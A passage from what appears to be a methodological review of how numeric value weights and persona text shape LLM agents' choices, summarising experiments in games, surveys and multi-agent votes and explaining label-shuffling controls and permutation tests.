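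The profiles also widened the range of values in the models' explanations, reducing the share of the ten most common from 81.6% to 51.3%. This is weaker evidence than the verdicts because, as Russo and colleagues acknowledge, an agent whose prompt names Punctuality can mention punctuality without changing its verdict.

### Moves in a game

A stronger sign that agents can turn a profile into choices comes from an experiment in which the profile and the actions have no words in common. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, assigned agents a social value orientation, which measures how much weight a person gives to another person's payoff relative to their own. The standard test has six items. In each one, the person chooses among nine ways to allocate points to themselves and someone else. If s is the average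 they allocate to themselves and o the average they allocate to the other, their orientation is an angle:

SVO = arctan((o − 50) / (s − 50))

Someone who always takes as many points as possible, and is generous only in the one item where that doesn't reduce their own points, averages 92.5 for themselves and 55.8 for the other person. Their angle is 8°. Someone who always picks the most equal option averages 82.2 and 74.7, for an angle of 37°. Both angles were among the three most common in the human sample. Angles between −12.04° and 22.45° count as individualistic, and those between 22.45° and 57.15° as cooperative.

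The six choices thus encode a weight by example. After the choices, the prompt also gives the resulting angle and a word for its category, with an instruction to act accordingly. The choices, the angle and the word always agree, so this is a matched prompt with three cues.

The agents then played a centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or pass. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. A player who ends the game gets 75% of the pot, and the other player gets 25%. If the player on the sixth and last turn passes, both players get nothing in one version (zero-end) and split the pot equally in the other (fair-end). Two purely selfish players who reasoned backwards from the last turn would end the game on the first, even though both could earn more later.

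Saponara and colleagues tested eight models: four from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, two versions of Qwen3.5, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-4-31B. They used each of the 56 profiles found among the human players. They measured the probability that the model's next token would be the one for taking, rather than sampling moves, and averaged it over the profiles, weighted by how common each was among the players.

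The profiles brought the models' behaviour closer to people's, but often not very close. The average error in the probability of taking fell from 0.32 to 0.24 in the zero-end game and from 0.46 to 0.28 in the fair-end game. The best combination of model and prompt in each game had an error of about 0.1. Even with the profiles, six of the eight models matched people less well than an agent that flipped a coin on every turn in the zero-end game, and three did in the fair-end game. The best match in the fair-end game came from GPT-5.4 Mini, but it may be partly luck, because that model had less than a 23% chance of passing a six-question test on the game's rules and payoffs.

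Whether an agent follows its profile is a separate question from whether it plays like people, and the evidence on it is better. The researchers pooled the models and, for each turn, fitted a curve relating the angle in the prompt to the probability of taking. More generous profiles led to less taking on every turn but one. On the third turn of the fair-end game, the fitted probability falls from about 70% at 8° to 35% at 37°. On the fourth turn of the zero-end game, it falls only from 64% to 58%.

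The exception is the last turn of the zero-end game, where passing would leave both players with nothing. There, a player who cares about the other has more reason to take, and the probability of taking rose slightly with the angle. An agent that had merely learned to pass whenever its prompt sounded generous would have passed more often as the angle increased. The prompt also called the two actions X and Y, so the agent had to connect the profile to the payoffs and could not rely on which action had a friendlier name.

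It is unclear whether the agent used the angle. The category word changes only when the angle crosses a boundary, so an agent that read the word and ignored the numbers would take equally often at 25° and 50°, which fall in the same category. The fitted curve can't show whether this happened, because it is smooth by construction and would slope downwards for that agent too. Comparing profiles within one category, or removing the word, would help.

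### Why questionnaires overstate control

The traits that a personality questionnaire measures are easy to identify from its questions. Cho and Cheong define extraversion as being outgoing, energetic, sociable and assertive, and the BFI asks people how far they agree that they are outgoing and sociable, full of energy, and assertive. An agent with an extraversion score of 80 out of 100 can recognise the words and convert the score into a 4 out of 5 without having any tendency to start conversations.

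The effect was much smaller when Cho and Cheong looked for the traits in conversation. They gave pairs of agents random trait scores and had each pair talk for 20 turns about a topic such as travel or anxiety. Three other language models read the conversations and judged which agent had more of a given trait, or whether the two were similar. The judges were right 35–47% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They may have misread some conversations, and agents with similar scores would be hard to tell apart, but this is still a large drop from correlations above 0.85.

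Even questionnaire results look worse when judged by how closely an agent's scores match the assigned ones, rather than by whether the two rise together. Cho and Cheong had 17 graduate students complete the IPIP-NEO-120, wrote each student's scores into a prompt, and gave the agent the same questionnaire. The typical difference between agent and student was about 1.8, against about 2.0 for random scores. Correlation does not detect such errors, because answers can rise steadily with the assigned score and still be far too high or too low throughout.

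A number can also fail to override a model's default behaviour. In another test, Cho and Cheong set a single trait to 100 out of 100 in an older model, Alpaca-7B. This raised average scores on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, but the neuroticism score was between 2.60 and 2.73 on a five-point scale, lower than the 3.01 the model scored with no personality prompt. Cho and Cheong suggest that safety training discourages models from expressing anger and anxiety. Something similar might happen in the queue decision if training has made a model so ready to help injured people that a high Authority weight barely matters.

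Every Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent got a perfect score on the trick questions, which is the clearest case of a number changing questionnaire answers but not task performance. Weatherhead and colleagues found that changing the temperature made no difference, and neither did removing the agents' earlier conversation. They then told 100 agents with low reflection levels that plausible wrong answers counted as correct role-playing. Half of these agents gave at least one of the tempting wrong answers, and such answers made up 10% of the total. The model could therefore answer like an unreflective person, but an assigned reflection level, in numbers or in words, was not enough to make it do so without an explicit sentence about the task.

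In models that did respond to the reflection level, the format made little difference. With 150 profiles, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave tempting wrong answers 21% of the time with numbers and 16% with verbal descriptions, a gap small enough to be chance. DeepSeek V4-Pro gave them 11% of the time with either format. Reasoning before answering mattered much more. Turning reasoning off reduced the rate from 17% to 2% in Claude Sonnet 5, and from 13% to 1% in DeepSeek V4-Pro. Reasoning may help the model work out what its character would get wrong. But it was not enough on its own to produce these errors, as GPT-5.6 Sol made only one in 2,400 answers, half of which used high reasoning effort. All of the centipede results come from models with reasoning turned off, so they may not hold for models that reason first.

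The agents that did make errors made them more uniformly than people do. Scores on the two reflection tests had a correlation of between 0.88 and 0.97 among these agents, but only 0.36 among people. Weatherhead and colleagues suggest that the models applied the assigned level as a general way of answering trick questions, whereas a person's reflection interacts with each question. A Care weight might likewise make an agent gentler in every scene without helping it judge when care should outweigh a rule.

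A number that has no effect on one task can still affect another. Weatherhead and colleagues also gave the agents two decisions to write about. In one, the agents had booked a restaurant for a friend's birthday dinner, but its reviews conflicted. In the other, a video on social media contradicted medical advice about a drug. The researchers recorded which of 15 behaviours, such as consulting official guidance, appeared in each response. In all seven runs, agents with higher reflection levels were more likely to consult official guidance, including in the four Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs where the level had no effect on the tests.

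The assigned level did not bring those agents close to human behaviour, though. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents consulted official guidance in 78–81% of responses, whereas people did so in 30%. In five runs, agents with higher levels were less likely to ask friends or family about the drug, although more reflective people were more likely to ask. The number seems to have shifted the agents towards a stereotype of careful thinking, in addition to their strong tendency to recommend official sources. These agents also only wrote about what they would do. None of the four experiments gave agents tools to open files, send messages or move someone up a queue, and such tools would give an agent more ways to depart from its questionnaire answers.

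The gap between questionnaire answers and actions also appears in models with no assigned profile. Saponara and colleagues gave the eight models the six-item sharing test and compared the results with how the same models played the centipede game by default. They found no relationship, though with only eight models they could have detected only a strong one. The test answers were also unstable. Reversing the order of the options changed some models' average angle, and GPT-5.4's answers went from self-interested to prosocial when it was asked to predict a participant's choice instead of making its own.

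## How much does persona text change, alone or beside a value profile?

Persona text can greatly change an agent's behaviour, but the size and direction of the change depend on the model, the task and the rest of the prompt. In one experiment, the story around the task had far more influence than the persona. Other details about an agent, such as its age and job, may make it less likely to express the values in its profile. The experiments below vary words and leave numeric weights out of the prompt, so they don't show whether weights can change behaviour as much as persona text can.

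### The same persona in three stories

An agent that reads every document before deciding may be following a careful persona, or it may be doing what people usually do in that kind of story. To separate these explanations, *The Story Shapes the Agent* (Wang, Lester and Srivastava, 2026) uses three investigation games with the same structure but different stories. The agent looks for the source of a disease on an island, a fault in a company's computer system, or the thief of a diamond in a Victorian mansion. Each game has four stages, and on each turn the agent can read a document, talk to a character, run a test or move to another location. It can use each source of information only once per stage.

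The researchers wrote ten personas based on learning styles. For example, one prefers to learn through conversation, one reads carefully and checks facts, and one thinks in high-level patterns. Each persona had the same description in all three games. The researchers tested each persona with three models (Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B) on seven cases per game, three times each, for 1,890 sessions. The design crosses persona with story.

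The story explained 5–31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. All three models read most in the computer story, talked most in the disease story and ran the most tests in the diamond story. These habits were often unhelpful. In the disease story, for instance, two of the three models succeeded less often in sessions where they talked more.

Personas still had large effects within a story. In the computer story, they explained up to 64% of the variation on average, and success rates in a single game ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona. But a persona's effect in one story poorly predicted its effect in another. A classifier trained and tested on the same game identified the persona from the agent's behaviour 31.9% of the time. When trained on one game and tested on another, it was right 10.4% of the time, close to the 10% expected from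 guessing among ten personas.

Three stories are a small sample, and the ratio would probably be lower if the stories were more alike or the personas more extreme. Even so, in the invented queue decision, moving the queue from a hospital to a passport office could change the agent's behaviour more than replacing text c with text a. A persona text with a large effect in the hospital might have little effect in the passport office.

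### When a persona works as an instruction

Wang and colleagues tested which personas kept their effects when the story changed. They measured 16 features of behaviour, such as the share of actions that were conversations. For each persona and game, they calculated how far each feature was from the game's average, then correlated these differences between games. A score of 1 means the persona shifted behaviour in the same way in every game, and 0 means the shifts were unrelated. The conversational persona had the highest average score, 0.44, and the high-level thinker had the lowest, −0.13.

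The researchers explain these differences by "behavioural anchors", which are features of an agent's behaviour that depart from the average in the same direction, and by more than 0.3 standard deviations, in all three games. The number of anchors accounted for 65% of the variation in consistency. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because anchors are identified from behaviour and not from the persona text, so a persona with many of them will have a high consistency score almost by definition.

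The number of action words in the persona text did not significantly predict whether a classifier could recognise the persona in another game. But the correlations were between 0.38 and 0.55, and with only ten personas a real relationship of that size could easily miss significance. One persona with no action words, a quick learner who skims and moves on, came second for consistency, while another with four came ninth. The researchers attribute the low rank to that persona's text, which recommends every kind of action equally.

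Rewriting a persona gives better evidence that its wording matters. The original conversational persona "strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion". An abstract version instead "values collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making". With GPT-4o, the rewrite reduced the consistency score from 0.22 to 0.01. A similar rewrite of the persona that wants to examine every source reduced its score from 0.86 to 0.37. (That is the persona that came ninth in the main experiment, so the score seems to depend heavily on the model or on which personas are in the comparison.)

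The abstract persona still raised the share of talking in the three games, by 0.12, 0.34 and 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.31, 0.88 and 0.72 for the original. The abstract version is also much harder to understand, so some of the loss may come from its jargon rather than the missing action words. A plain sentence such as "you value other people's views" would have been a better test.

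Perhaps naming an action helps because it lets the model skip deciding which action serves a value, the step that a value profile is supposed to control. The conversational persona came with a reminder to start with conversations, and talking was one of the agent's four options, so the model could match the words to the option without working out what a sociable investigator would want. If the persona text only describes someone who values shared understanding, the model has to decide which action serves that value, and the story may then push it towards documents or tests.

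In the queue decision, "you let injured people go first" would be an instruction of this kind, whereas text c, "you look after people first", doesn't mention queues or injuries. Both would probably produce the same behaviour in the original scene. But if someone with a grazed knee wanted to pass a person who was having trouble breathing, an agent that cared about people should keep the rule, while an agent following the instruction would let the person with the grazed knee go first.

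This example also shows that a low consistency score doesn't prove an agent has ignored its values. The score is high when a persona produces the same actions in every story, but a value may call for different actions in different stories. A careful investigator could reasonably read manuals in one game and run tests in another.

Explicit instructions did not remove the story's influence either. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to make at least 60% of its actions one type (reading, talking or testing). The instruction increased the chosen action in eight of the nine combinations of instruction and game, but the action's share still varied by 17–27 percentage points between games. The exception was testing in the diamond story, which did not increase. The researchers suggest that the story had already pushed testing to its maximum. If so, that maximum was far below 60%, because tests made up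 only about 18% of GPT-4o's actions in that game in another comparison.

### Why "play safely" led to more captures

In Jain and Kumar (2026), in *LUDOBENCH*, the personas do name actions, but most of them had weak effects. Ludo is a board game in which players roll a die and race four pieces home. Landing on an opponent's piece captures it and sends it back to the start, except on certain safe squares. The researchers gave six models 480 board positions, with no persona or with one of four:

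- **aggressive**, which puts capturing opponents first
- **greedy**, which puts moving pieces towards home first
- **safe**, which puts reaching safe squares and avoiding risk first
- **unforgiving**, which retaliates against opponents who have captured its pieces

On a scale where 1 means behaviour shifted exactly as the persona specified, most combinations of model and persona scored between 0.3 and 0.5. Only Qwen-2.5-7B with the aggressive persona (0.93) and Qwen-Plus with the greedy one (0.83) scored clearly higher. Even without a persona, Qwen-2.5-7B made illegal moves about 40% of the time, so its preferences are hard to interpret.

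The safe persona seemed to have the opposite of its intended effect on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The table shows how often each model captured when it could have moved to a safe square instead.

| Model | No persona | Aggressive | Greedy | Safe | Unforgiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 66% | 84% | 75% | 88% | 72% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61% | 71% | 80% | 63% | 39% |
| Qwen-Plus | 42% | 15% | 53% | 40% | 15% |
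| Gemma 3 12B | 34% | 14% | 17% | 11% | 17% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 29% | 19% | 21% | 9% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 10% | 20% | 23% | 15% | 25% |

Jain and Kumar conclude that persona instructions interact unpredictably with a model's existing biases. But all four personas made Haiku capture more often, including the greedy one, which ranks captures below progress. All four made Gemma and Llama capture less often, including the aggressive one. Adding any persona text may have had an effect, whatever the text recommended. A placebo profile of the same length and form, but with no advice about captures or safety, would test this.

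Comparing personas with each other avoids much of the problem, because every prompt then contains a persona. Four of the six models captured 3 to 10 percentage points less often with the safe persona than with the aggressive one, while Haiku captured 4 points more often. There were only 40 boards of this type, so 10 points is about four boards. Qwen-Plus was the clear exception, capturing on 40% of boards when told to be safe and 15% when told to be aggressive.

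The models may also have had trouble working out which moves were captures. The prompt gave the pieces' positions as numbers and did not list the legal moves. With no persona, each model matched a look-ahead search program's move on only 40–46% of boards. The aggressive persona made Qwen-Plus capture less often when the alternative was a safe square, but raised its captures from 20% to 93% when the alternative was getting a piece home. Confusion about the board would explain that pattern more easily than a dislike of capturing. The prompt for the queue decision can state plainly what each action does, so a persona text might work better there than in Ludo.

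Text with no persona or values in it could also change the models' moves. When told that an opponent had captured one of its pieces earlier, Qwen-Plus chose a different move on 33% of otherwise identical boards, and DeepSeek-Chat did so on 20%. The other four models did so on 0–6%.

### One sentence or a set of answers

A researcher can also convey a value through example answers. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, compared this method with naming the value. One prompt contained answers to a moral questionnaire and presented them as the model's own. For example, the answers agreed with the Care items to convey that the model endorsed Care, or disagreed with them to convey that it rejected Care. The other prompt used one sentence to describe the model as a person who strongly endorses or rejects the value.

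Twelve models then answered the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, which places people on an economic axis and a social axis, each running from −10 to 10. The table shows the average shift from rejecting a value to endorsing it. Positive numbers mean a shift to the economic right or towards social authoritarianism. The last column shows how closely the models agreed on the direction of the shift, from 0 (their directions cancelled out) to 1 (they all moved the same way), with the figure for the answers first and the figure for the sentence second.

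| Value | Answers (economic, social) | Sentence (economic, social) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.76, −3.67 | −7.26, −5.47 | 0.57, 0.74 |
| Fairness | −6.52, −3.89 | −6.54, −4.26 | 0.61, 0.67 |
| Loyalty | 1.81, 5.36 | 1.02, 8.61 | 0.63, 0.94 |
| Authority | 2.90, 6.80 | 2.91, 9.12 | 0.87, 0.96 |
| Purity | 0.61, 4.83 | 0.76, 7.17 | 0.58, 0.82 |
| Utilitarianism | 2.35, 1.95 | 1.29, 1.03 | 0.75, 0.22 |
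| Deontology | −1.49, −0.68 | −2.15, 0.89 | 0.36, 0.44 |

For most values, both methods moved the models in the same direction. With all five moral foundations, the sentence produced larger shifts overall and more agreement than the answers did. Naming a foundation was enough to shift the models considerably, so in prompts like "Authority 0.8", the label may cause much of the effect attributed to the number.

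Naming a value was less effective when the models did not share an interpretation of the name. Utilitarianism judges actions by their total benefit, and deontology judges them by duties and rules. The models largely agreed (0.75) on the political direction implied by a set of utilitarian judgements about historical events, but agreement fell to 0.22 when the prompt only named utilitarianism. For deontology, the average social shift changed sign between the two methods, but agreement was low with both, so the average describes few of the models well.

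The role in the prompt also affected how strongly the models responded to a profile. In a further version, the same answers belonged to a voter, and the model had to choose the political positions most likely to attract that voter. Authority then moved the models by 9.28 points on the social axis, about a third more than the 6.80 points when the answers were the model's own.

These experiments measured only questionnaire answers, which may not carry over to actions. Yuan and colleagues also compared only full endorsement with full rejection, so the results don't show whether either method could convey an intermediate strength, which is what numeric weights are for.

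### Stated values and demographic details

Many simulations give agents a biography as well as values. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026), the biography seems to have made agents less faithful to the values. The researchers built about 1,200 agents from respondents to the World Values Survey, a large international survey of beliefs and attitudes. They placed each respondent on two scales that political scientists use to compare cultures. One runs from traditional values (religion, family, authority) to secular ones, and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression (autonomy, trust, tolerance).

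The prompt explained both scales in words and gave the agent's position on each in a short phrase beginning "You prefer", with no numeric weights. It also included a randomly assigned communication style and a short biography based on the respondent's age, country, education, work, religion and other details. The agents then discussed topics such as water limits for farmers, remote work and the retirement age. A separate model, Gemini-3-Flash, read each agent's first two conversations and judged its values. Under the strict criterion, an agent counted as faithful only if it clearly leaned towards its assigned side.

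The researchers later repeated the simulation with 82 agents and no demographic details.

| Faithful under the strict criterion | With demographic details | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 71.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 44.6% | 68.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% | 39.0% |

With only 82 agents, each figure in the last column has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The increases for GPT-4o and Gemini are much too large to be sampling noise, but the one for Gemma could be.

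Removing the details may not have caused the whole increase. The 82 agents covered all combinations of positions on the two scales evenly, while the full sample followed the survey. About 20% of the full sample had a middle position on both scales, compared with one in nine, or 11%, in an even sample. Atif and colleagues found that agents in the middle were far less likely to be faithful than those with a clear position, so the smaller sample would probably have been more faithful even with its biographies included. Running the same 82 agents with and without their details would show how much of the increase came from the text.

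The judge, Gemini-3-Flash, is another source of uncertainty. On 40 conversations, it agreed only moderately with two human annotators (0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Its prompt also included details about the participant, although the judge had instructions not to rely on demographic stereotypes. If the biographies influenced the judge, removing them could have changed its verdicts even if the agents had said the same things.

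The communication styles give stronger evidence that irrelevant text can interfere with values, because the researchers assigned them at random. A persuasive style multiplied the odds of being unfaithful by 3.3 for Gemini and Gemma and by 5.0 for GPT-4o, relative to the reference style. The instruction to persuade does not mention religion or economic security. Atif and colleagues suggest that the instruction encourages the model to make the most effective arguments, whether or not they fit its assigned values.

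Few agents changed their apparent values in later conversations. Under the strict criterion, 1.9–6.4% of agents with biographies drifted, compared with 3.7–8.5% of those without. Low drift does not mean that the profile was working, since an agent that never expressed its assigned values can also be stable. Many agents with traditional values and a middle position on the second scale ended up on the survival side. The topics may partly explain this, because discussions about wages, prices and pensions give an agent many reasons to mention economic security.

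### Every value or only the relevant ones

The previous experiment removed text that was not about values. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* shows that even a description of someone's values can contain too much. The researchers used questionnaire scores from 152 people on 19 values, a finer division of Schwartz's original ten. They gave language models scenarios in which someone asks for advice and two or more values conflict.

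The full-profile prompt turned each score into a verbal label, from "Strongly prioritizes" to "Much lower priority", and defined all 19 values. Another prompt mentioned only the values that mattered most for that person and that scenario. To select them, a program calculated

sᵥ = uᵥ × rᵥ

for each value v. Here uᵥ is the person's score relative to their own average, and rᵥ is the value's relevance to the scenario, which a language model rated as 0, 0.5 or 1. The prompt told the model to favour the two values with the highest sᵥ, and to give less priority to up to two relevant values that the person cared about less than average.

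Another model then rated how strongly each response expressed the relevant values. The researchers compared the resulting ranking with the person's own ranking, using a correlation that is 1 when the two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Information in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.131 | 0.064 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 0.067 |
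| All 19 values in words | 0.292 | 0.214 |
| Only the most relevant values | 0.372 | 0.354 |

Demographic details hardly helped, which is plausible because people of the same age and politics can have different values. The full profile worked better, and a much shorter list worked better still. The difference between the last two rows may be because the shorter prompt had less irrelevant text, because it included instructions on what to favour and what to play down, or both. Removing the part about lower priorities made the responses match people's profiles less well.

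The scoring covered only the values that the same relevance ratings had identified, which also gave the shorter prompt an advantage. A model given all 19 values had to infer which ones counted. Human readers noticed a smaller change than the correlations might suggest. On a six-point scale, they rated the selected values at 4.62 in responses to the shorter prompt and 4.44 in responses written without personal information.

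People's numerical scores affect this system's responses through a multiplication outside the language model. The program uses the numbers to choose values, then gives the model words instead of numbers, so the model doesn't have to interpret a long list of weights. An agent with 19 weights in its prompt might barely respond to the one for Care because it fails to notice that Care is relevant to the queue, even if it could use the number once someone pointed this out.

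Better selection didn't help everyone equally. Across the methods tested, responses matched profiles least well for people who most valued power, status and achievement. The researchers suspect that these priorities conflict with the models' default tendency to be cautious and helpful. Persona text that describes something close to a model's default behaviour can look effective partly because the model would have behaved much the same without it.

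### Personas whose parts disagree

A realistic persona can contain conflicting values. Someone may believe in God and support abortion rights, or distrust most people and still take part in politics. *Exploring the value-action gap* (Lakerveld, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared four such incongruous personas with four moderate ones and four extreme but consistent ones. Each persona was a list of ten cultural variables, such as religiosity, social trust and national pride, each with a value given in words.

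The models read a moral dilemma and, in separate questions, rated how strongly they agreed with a value and chose among six actions, three that supported the value and three that opposed it. Lakerveld placed both answers on a scale from −1 to 1 and measured the distance between them, so a model whose actions matched its stated values would score close to 0.

Across six models, moderate personas reduced the distance most. For Qwen3.6 27B, it fell from 0.642 with no persona to 0.379 with moderate personas, 0.491 with extreme ones and 0.563 with incongruous ones. Incongruous personas did worse than the other two kinds in every model, and in GPT-OSS 20B they increased the distance from 0.564 to 0.647.

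Moderate personas did well partly because of the scale. An agent that always answers near the middle will have a small distance between its statements and its actions, even if the two are on opposite sides of the midpoint. Extreme personas did best on a measure of whether statements and actions were on the same side, and moderate ones sometimes did worse than no persona. Neither measure tests whether the answers fit the persona, so an agent could ignore its religious beliefs in both answers and still look consistent.

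This result is a reason for caution about mixed prompts in the crossed design. An agent with weights C and text a has a persona whose parts disagree, as Lakerveld's incongruous personas do. Its behaviour might therefore reflect the contradiction as well as the strength of each cue. Liu and colleagues, whose earlier work Lakerveld cites, found that models tend to simplify such personas into consistent stereotypes. In the queue decision, a model that did this might follow whichever cue fitted a familiar type and ignore the other. The mixed cells would still show which cue had more influence, but they might underestimate the effect the weaker cue could have in a prompt without a contradiction.

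Lakerveld also tested two ways of writing the personas. A labelled list of variables narrowed the gap between values and actions more than natural sentences such as "Children should be obedient and believe in God". The list's entries were phrases such as "sometimes justifiable", so its advantage can't come from numbers, even though the list resembles a set of value labels with weights. The advantage could come from the clear labels, the lack of distracting detail, or the direct statement of the persona's position on the cultural map, which was part of the list format.

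### What this implies for numbers

Three of these experiments compared different ways of putting values into words, so they didn't directly test numeric weights. Yuan and colleagues compared a sentence with a set of answers, *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* compared a long verbal profile with a short one, and Lakerveld compared a list with sentences. Atif and colleagues also stated the values in words and changed only the text around them. The two experiments on games varied personas without giving the agents a value profile. The nearest thing to a weight was the instruction to make 60% of actions a certain type, which specified how often to act rather than how much a value should count.

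The short profiles that worked well in the results on demographic details and relevant values were written in words, so those results don't directly support numeric profiles, even though a list of weights is also short and has no biography. Weatherhead and colleagues compared numbers with verbal descriptions, but for personality and thinking style, not for values.

The weak effect of personas in Ludo isn't evidence that numbers work better either. A model that can't tell which move is a capture will have the same difficulty with "Aggression 0.8" as with an instruction to be aggressive. The story could also limit the effect of both forms of a profile. If a hospital setting already makes the agent break the rule in nearly every run, neither C nor c can raise the rate much, and the two could look equally weak because of the setting rather than the format.

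A persona text can have an unfair advantage over weights if it names the action under study, as "you let injured people go first" does. Text c avoids this, but its "first" still expresses a ranking in words, and an agent that needs only the ranking would lose nothing without the numbers.

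## What does shuffling the value labels show?

A shuffled-label control shows different things depending on what the researcher shuffles. The researcher can move the weights to different value labels and keep the persona text, move the weights and rewrite the text to match, give whole profiles to other agents, or shuffle the agents' profiles only in the analysis. A paper could call any of these "shuffling the labels", but only the first can separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the text.

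### Moving the weights and keeping the text

The invented agent has Care 0.8, Authority 0.2 and the text "you look after people first". Swapping its two numbers gives Care 0.2 and Authority 0.8. This changes only which number belongs to which label, while the model, scene, text, labels and digits in the prompt stay the same. Replacing 0.8 with 0.5 would be a less clean test, because it would change the numbers in the prompt and their total.

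Doing this to both invented agents produces the two mixed prompts of the crossed design, so their rates are already known.

| | First agent | Second agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | C with c: 80% | A with a: 25% | 55 |
| Weights swapped, text kept | A with c: 70% | C with a: 35% | 35 |
| Weights and text both swapped | A with a: 25% | C with c: 80% | −55 |

Swapping only the weights shrinks the gap from 55 to 35 points. As in the crossed design, the two gaps are T + W and T − W, so

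- effect of the weights: W = (55 − 35) / 2 = 10
- effect of the text: T = (55 + 35) / 2 = 45

The swap changes the weights from reinforcing the text to counteracting it, so the 20-point drop is twice the effect of the weights, and the remaining 35-point gap understates the effect of the text. An agent that ignored the numbers would keep the gap at 55 points, and one that ignored the text would reverse it to −55.

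The formulas give average effects, which can mislead when the weights and text interact. For the agent that needs only one cue in favour of care, both versions break the rule 80% of the time after the swap, so the gap is 0. Someone who saw only the gap might conclude that the text did nothing, but the first version stays at 80% while the second rises from 25%. Researchers should therefore report the separate rates as well as the gap.

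If swapping the weights does not change the agent's behaviour, the weights had no detectable effect when combined with that persona text, though they might have one in another prompt or scene.

As a comparison, the researcher can also shuffle whole lines, so that "Authority 0.2" comes before "Care 0.8". Each value keeps its weight, so any difference in behaviour comes from the layout or from chance. Swapping the numbers should change behaviour clearly more than reordering the lines does.

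### Moving the text as well

If the researcher also rewrites the persona text to match the new weights, the two agents swap complete profiles and the gap becomes −55. This would happen whether the weights or the persona text had caused the original gap. The reversal shows only that the gap came from the profiles rather than from another difference between the agents. If the gap stayed at 55, some other difference, such as the agents' memories, would have to explain it.

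A researcher can run this version by accident if a program writes the persona text from the weights, because shuffling the weights before that step also changes the text. The same applies to any wording that depends on a number, such as the category word in Saponara and colleagues' prompts.

### Giving whole profiles to other agents

If two agents run on the same model and their prompts differ only in the profile, swapping the profiles makes each agent a copy of the other, so the swap shows only how much the rates vary between runs. If the agents also differ in another respect, such as their underlying model, biography or position in a community, the swap shows whether each agent's behaviour changes with its profile or stays the same.

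In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) used this method with identity tags instead of value profiles. They formed groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents running on different families of language model, such as Qwen and Gemma. In the game Leader Election, the group had to agree on a leader. In the game Exclusion, it had to agree on members to remove, one at a time. Each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others. Neither game rewarded agents for siding with their own model family.

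Each agent's prompt gave a family name for that agent and for each of the others. In some runs the names were true, and in others the researchers shuffled them so that every agent had a false one. They then measured how often each agent's next vote matched a vote that another agent had sent it, and used these matches to find clusters of agents that tended to agree. A score of 0 means the clusters were unrelated to the names, and 1 means they matched the names exactly. The table gives the scores for 12 agents from four families of equal size. The last row gives the scores for a version of Leader Election in which the leader also answered a difficult science question for the group.

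| | True tags | Shuffled tags: match with the tags | Shuffled tags: match with the real models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Exclusion | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Science questions | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

The factions matched the tags much more closely than they matched the real models, and groups without tags hardly split. This is strong evidence that the tags caused the split, because the shuffle separated them from the models they normally describe.

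The shuffle alone doesn't show why the tags had this effect. Agents might, for instance, have had opinions about Qwen or Gemma, so Del Giudice and colleagues replaced the family names with colours such as teal and coral. The factions followed the colours too. A tag evidently didn't need a meaning to divide the group, but a value label does need one, because the queue agent could learn nothing about an injured person from "Teal 0.8". The tags were also visible to the whole group, whereas a value profile usually appears only in its own agent's prompt. The experiment shows that the method can work, but not how agents will respond to shuffled values.

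In Leader Election, the shuffled tags produced weaker factions than the true ones. With nine agents from three equal families, the score fell from 0.53 to 0.35. It also fell with colours, from 0.43 to 0.28, and confusion over false names wouldn't explain that drop because a colour isn't a false name for a model. Agents with the same true tag may have agreed more often because they also ran on the same model. As in a matched prompt, two causes would then have favoured the same result. This can't fully explain the findings, because in Exclusion shuffling the colours raised the score from 0.82 to 0.95.

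### Shuffling only in the analysis

A researcher can also test the link between profiles and behaviour without running any agent again. The idea is to pair each agent's behaviour with a randomly chosen profile and check whether the real pairs fit better than the random ones. This is called a permutation test. For a set of queue agents with various Care weights, it could work like this:

1. Calculate the correlation between the agents' Care weights and their rule-breaking rates.
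2. Deal out the profiles to the agents at random, using each profile once and leaving the rates unchanged.
3. Calculate the correlation again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times, and count the number of shuffles, b, in which the correlation is at least as high as the real one.
5. Calculate p = (1 + b) / (1 + B).

If 19 of 999 shuffles match or exceed the real correlation, then p = (19 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.02. The formula adds 1 to both counts to include the real pairing, which is as likely as any shuffled one if the profiles are unrelated to behaviour, so p is never zero.

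Del Giudice and colleagues ran this test with 1,000 shuffles per game, comparing agreement among agents with the same tag to agreement between agents with different tags. They then combined the p-values from 50 games using a method that takes the logarithm of each, so none of them could be zero.

Having few agents limits how small p can get, and running more shuffles doesn't remove that limit. Nine agents can form three groups of three in only 280 ways, so random shuffling reproduces even a perfect split about once in 280 attempts, and p will rarely be much below 0.004. The two invented agents allow only two pairings, so the smallest possible p is 0.5, however many times each agent faces the queue.

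The test also assumes that the shuffled items would be interchangeable if the profiles had no effect. If half the agents meet someone having a heart attack and the other half meet someone with a grazed knee, the researcher should shuffle profiles only within each half. When the same profile appears in several scenes or models, the researcher should move all of its records together to avoid treating them as independent (pseudoreplication).

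A low p-value shows that behaviour is related to the profiles. But if the prompts were matched, each shuffle moves the weights and text together, so the test can't separate their effects. A high p-value means the test didn't detect a relation. There may be no effect, too few agents, or a poor measure of behaviour.

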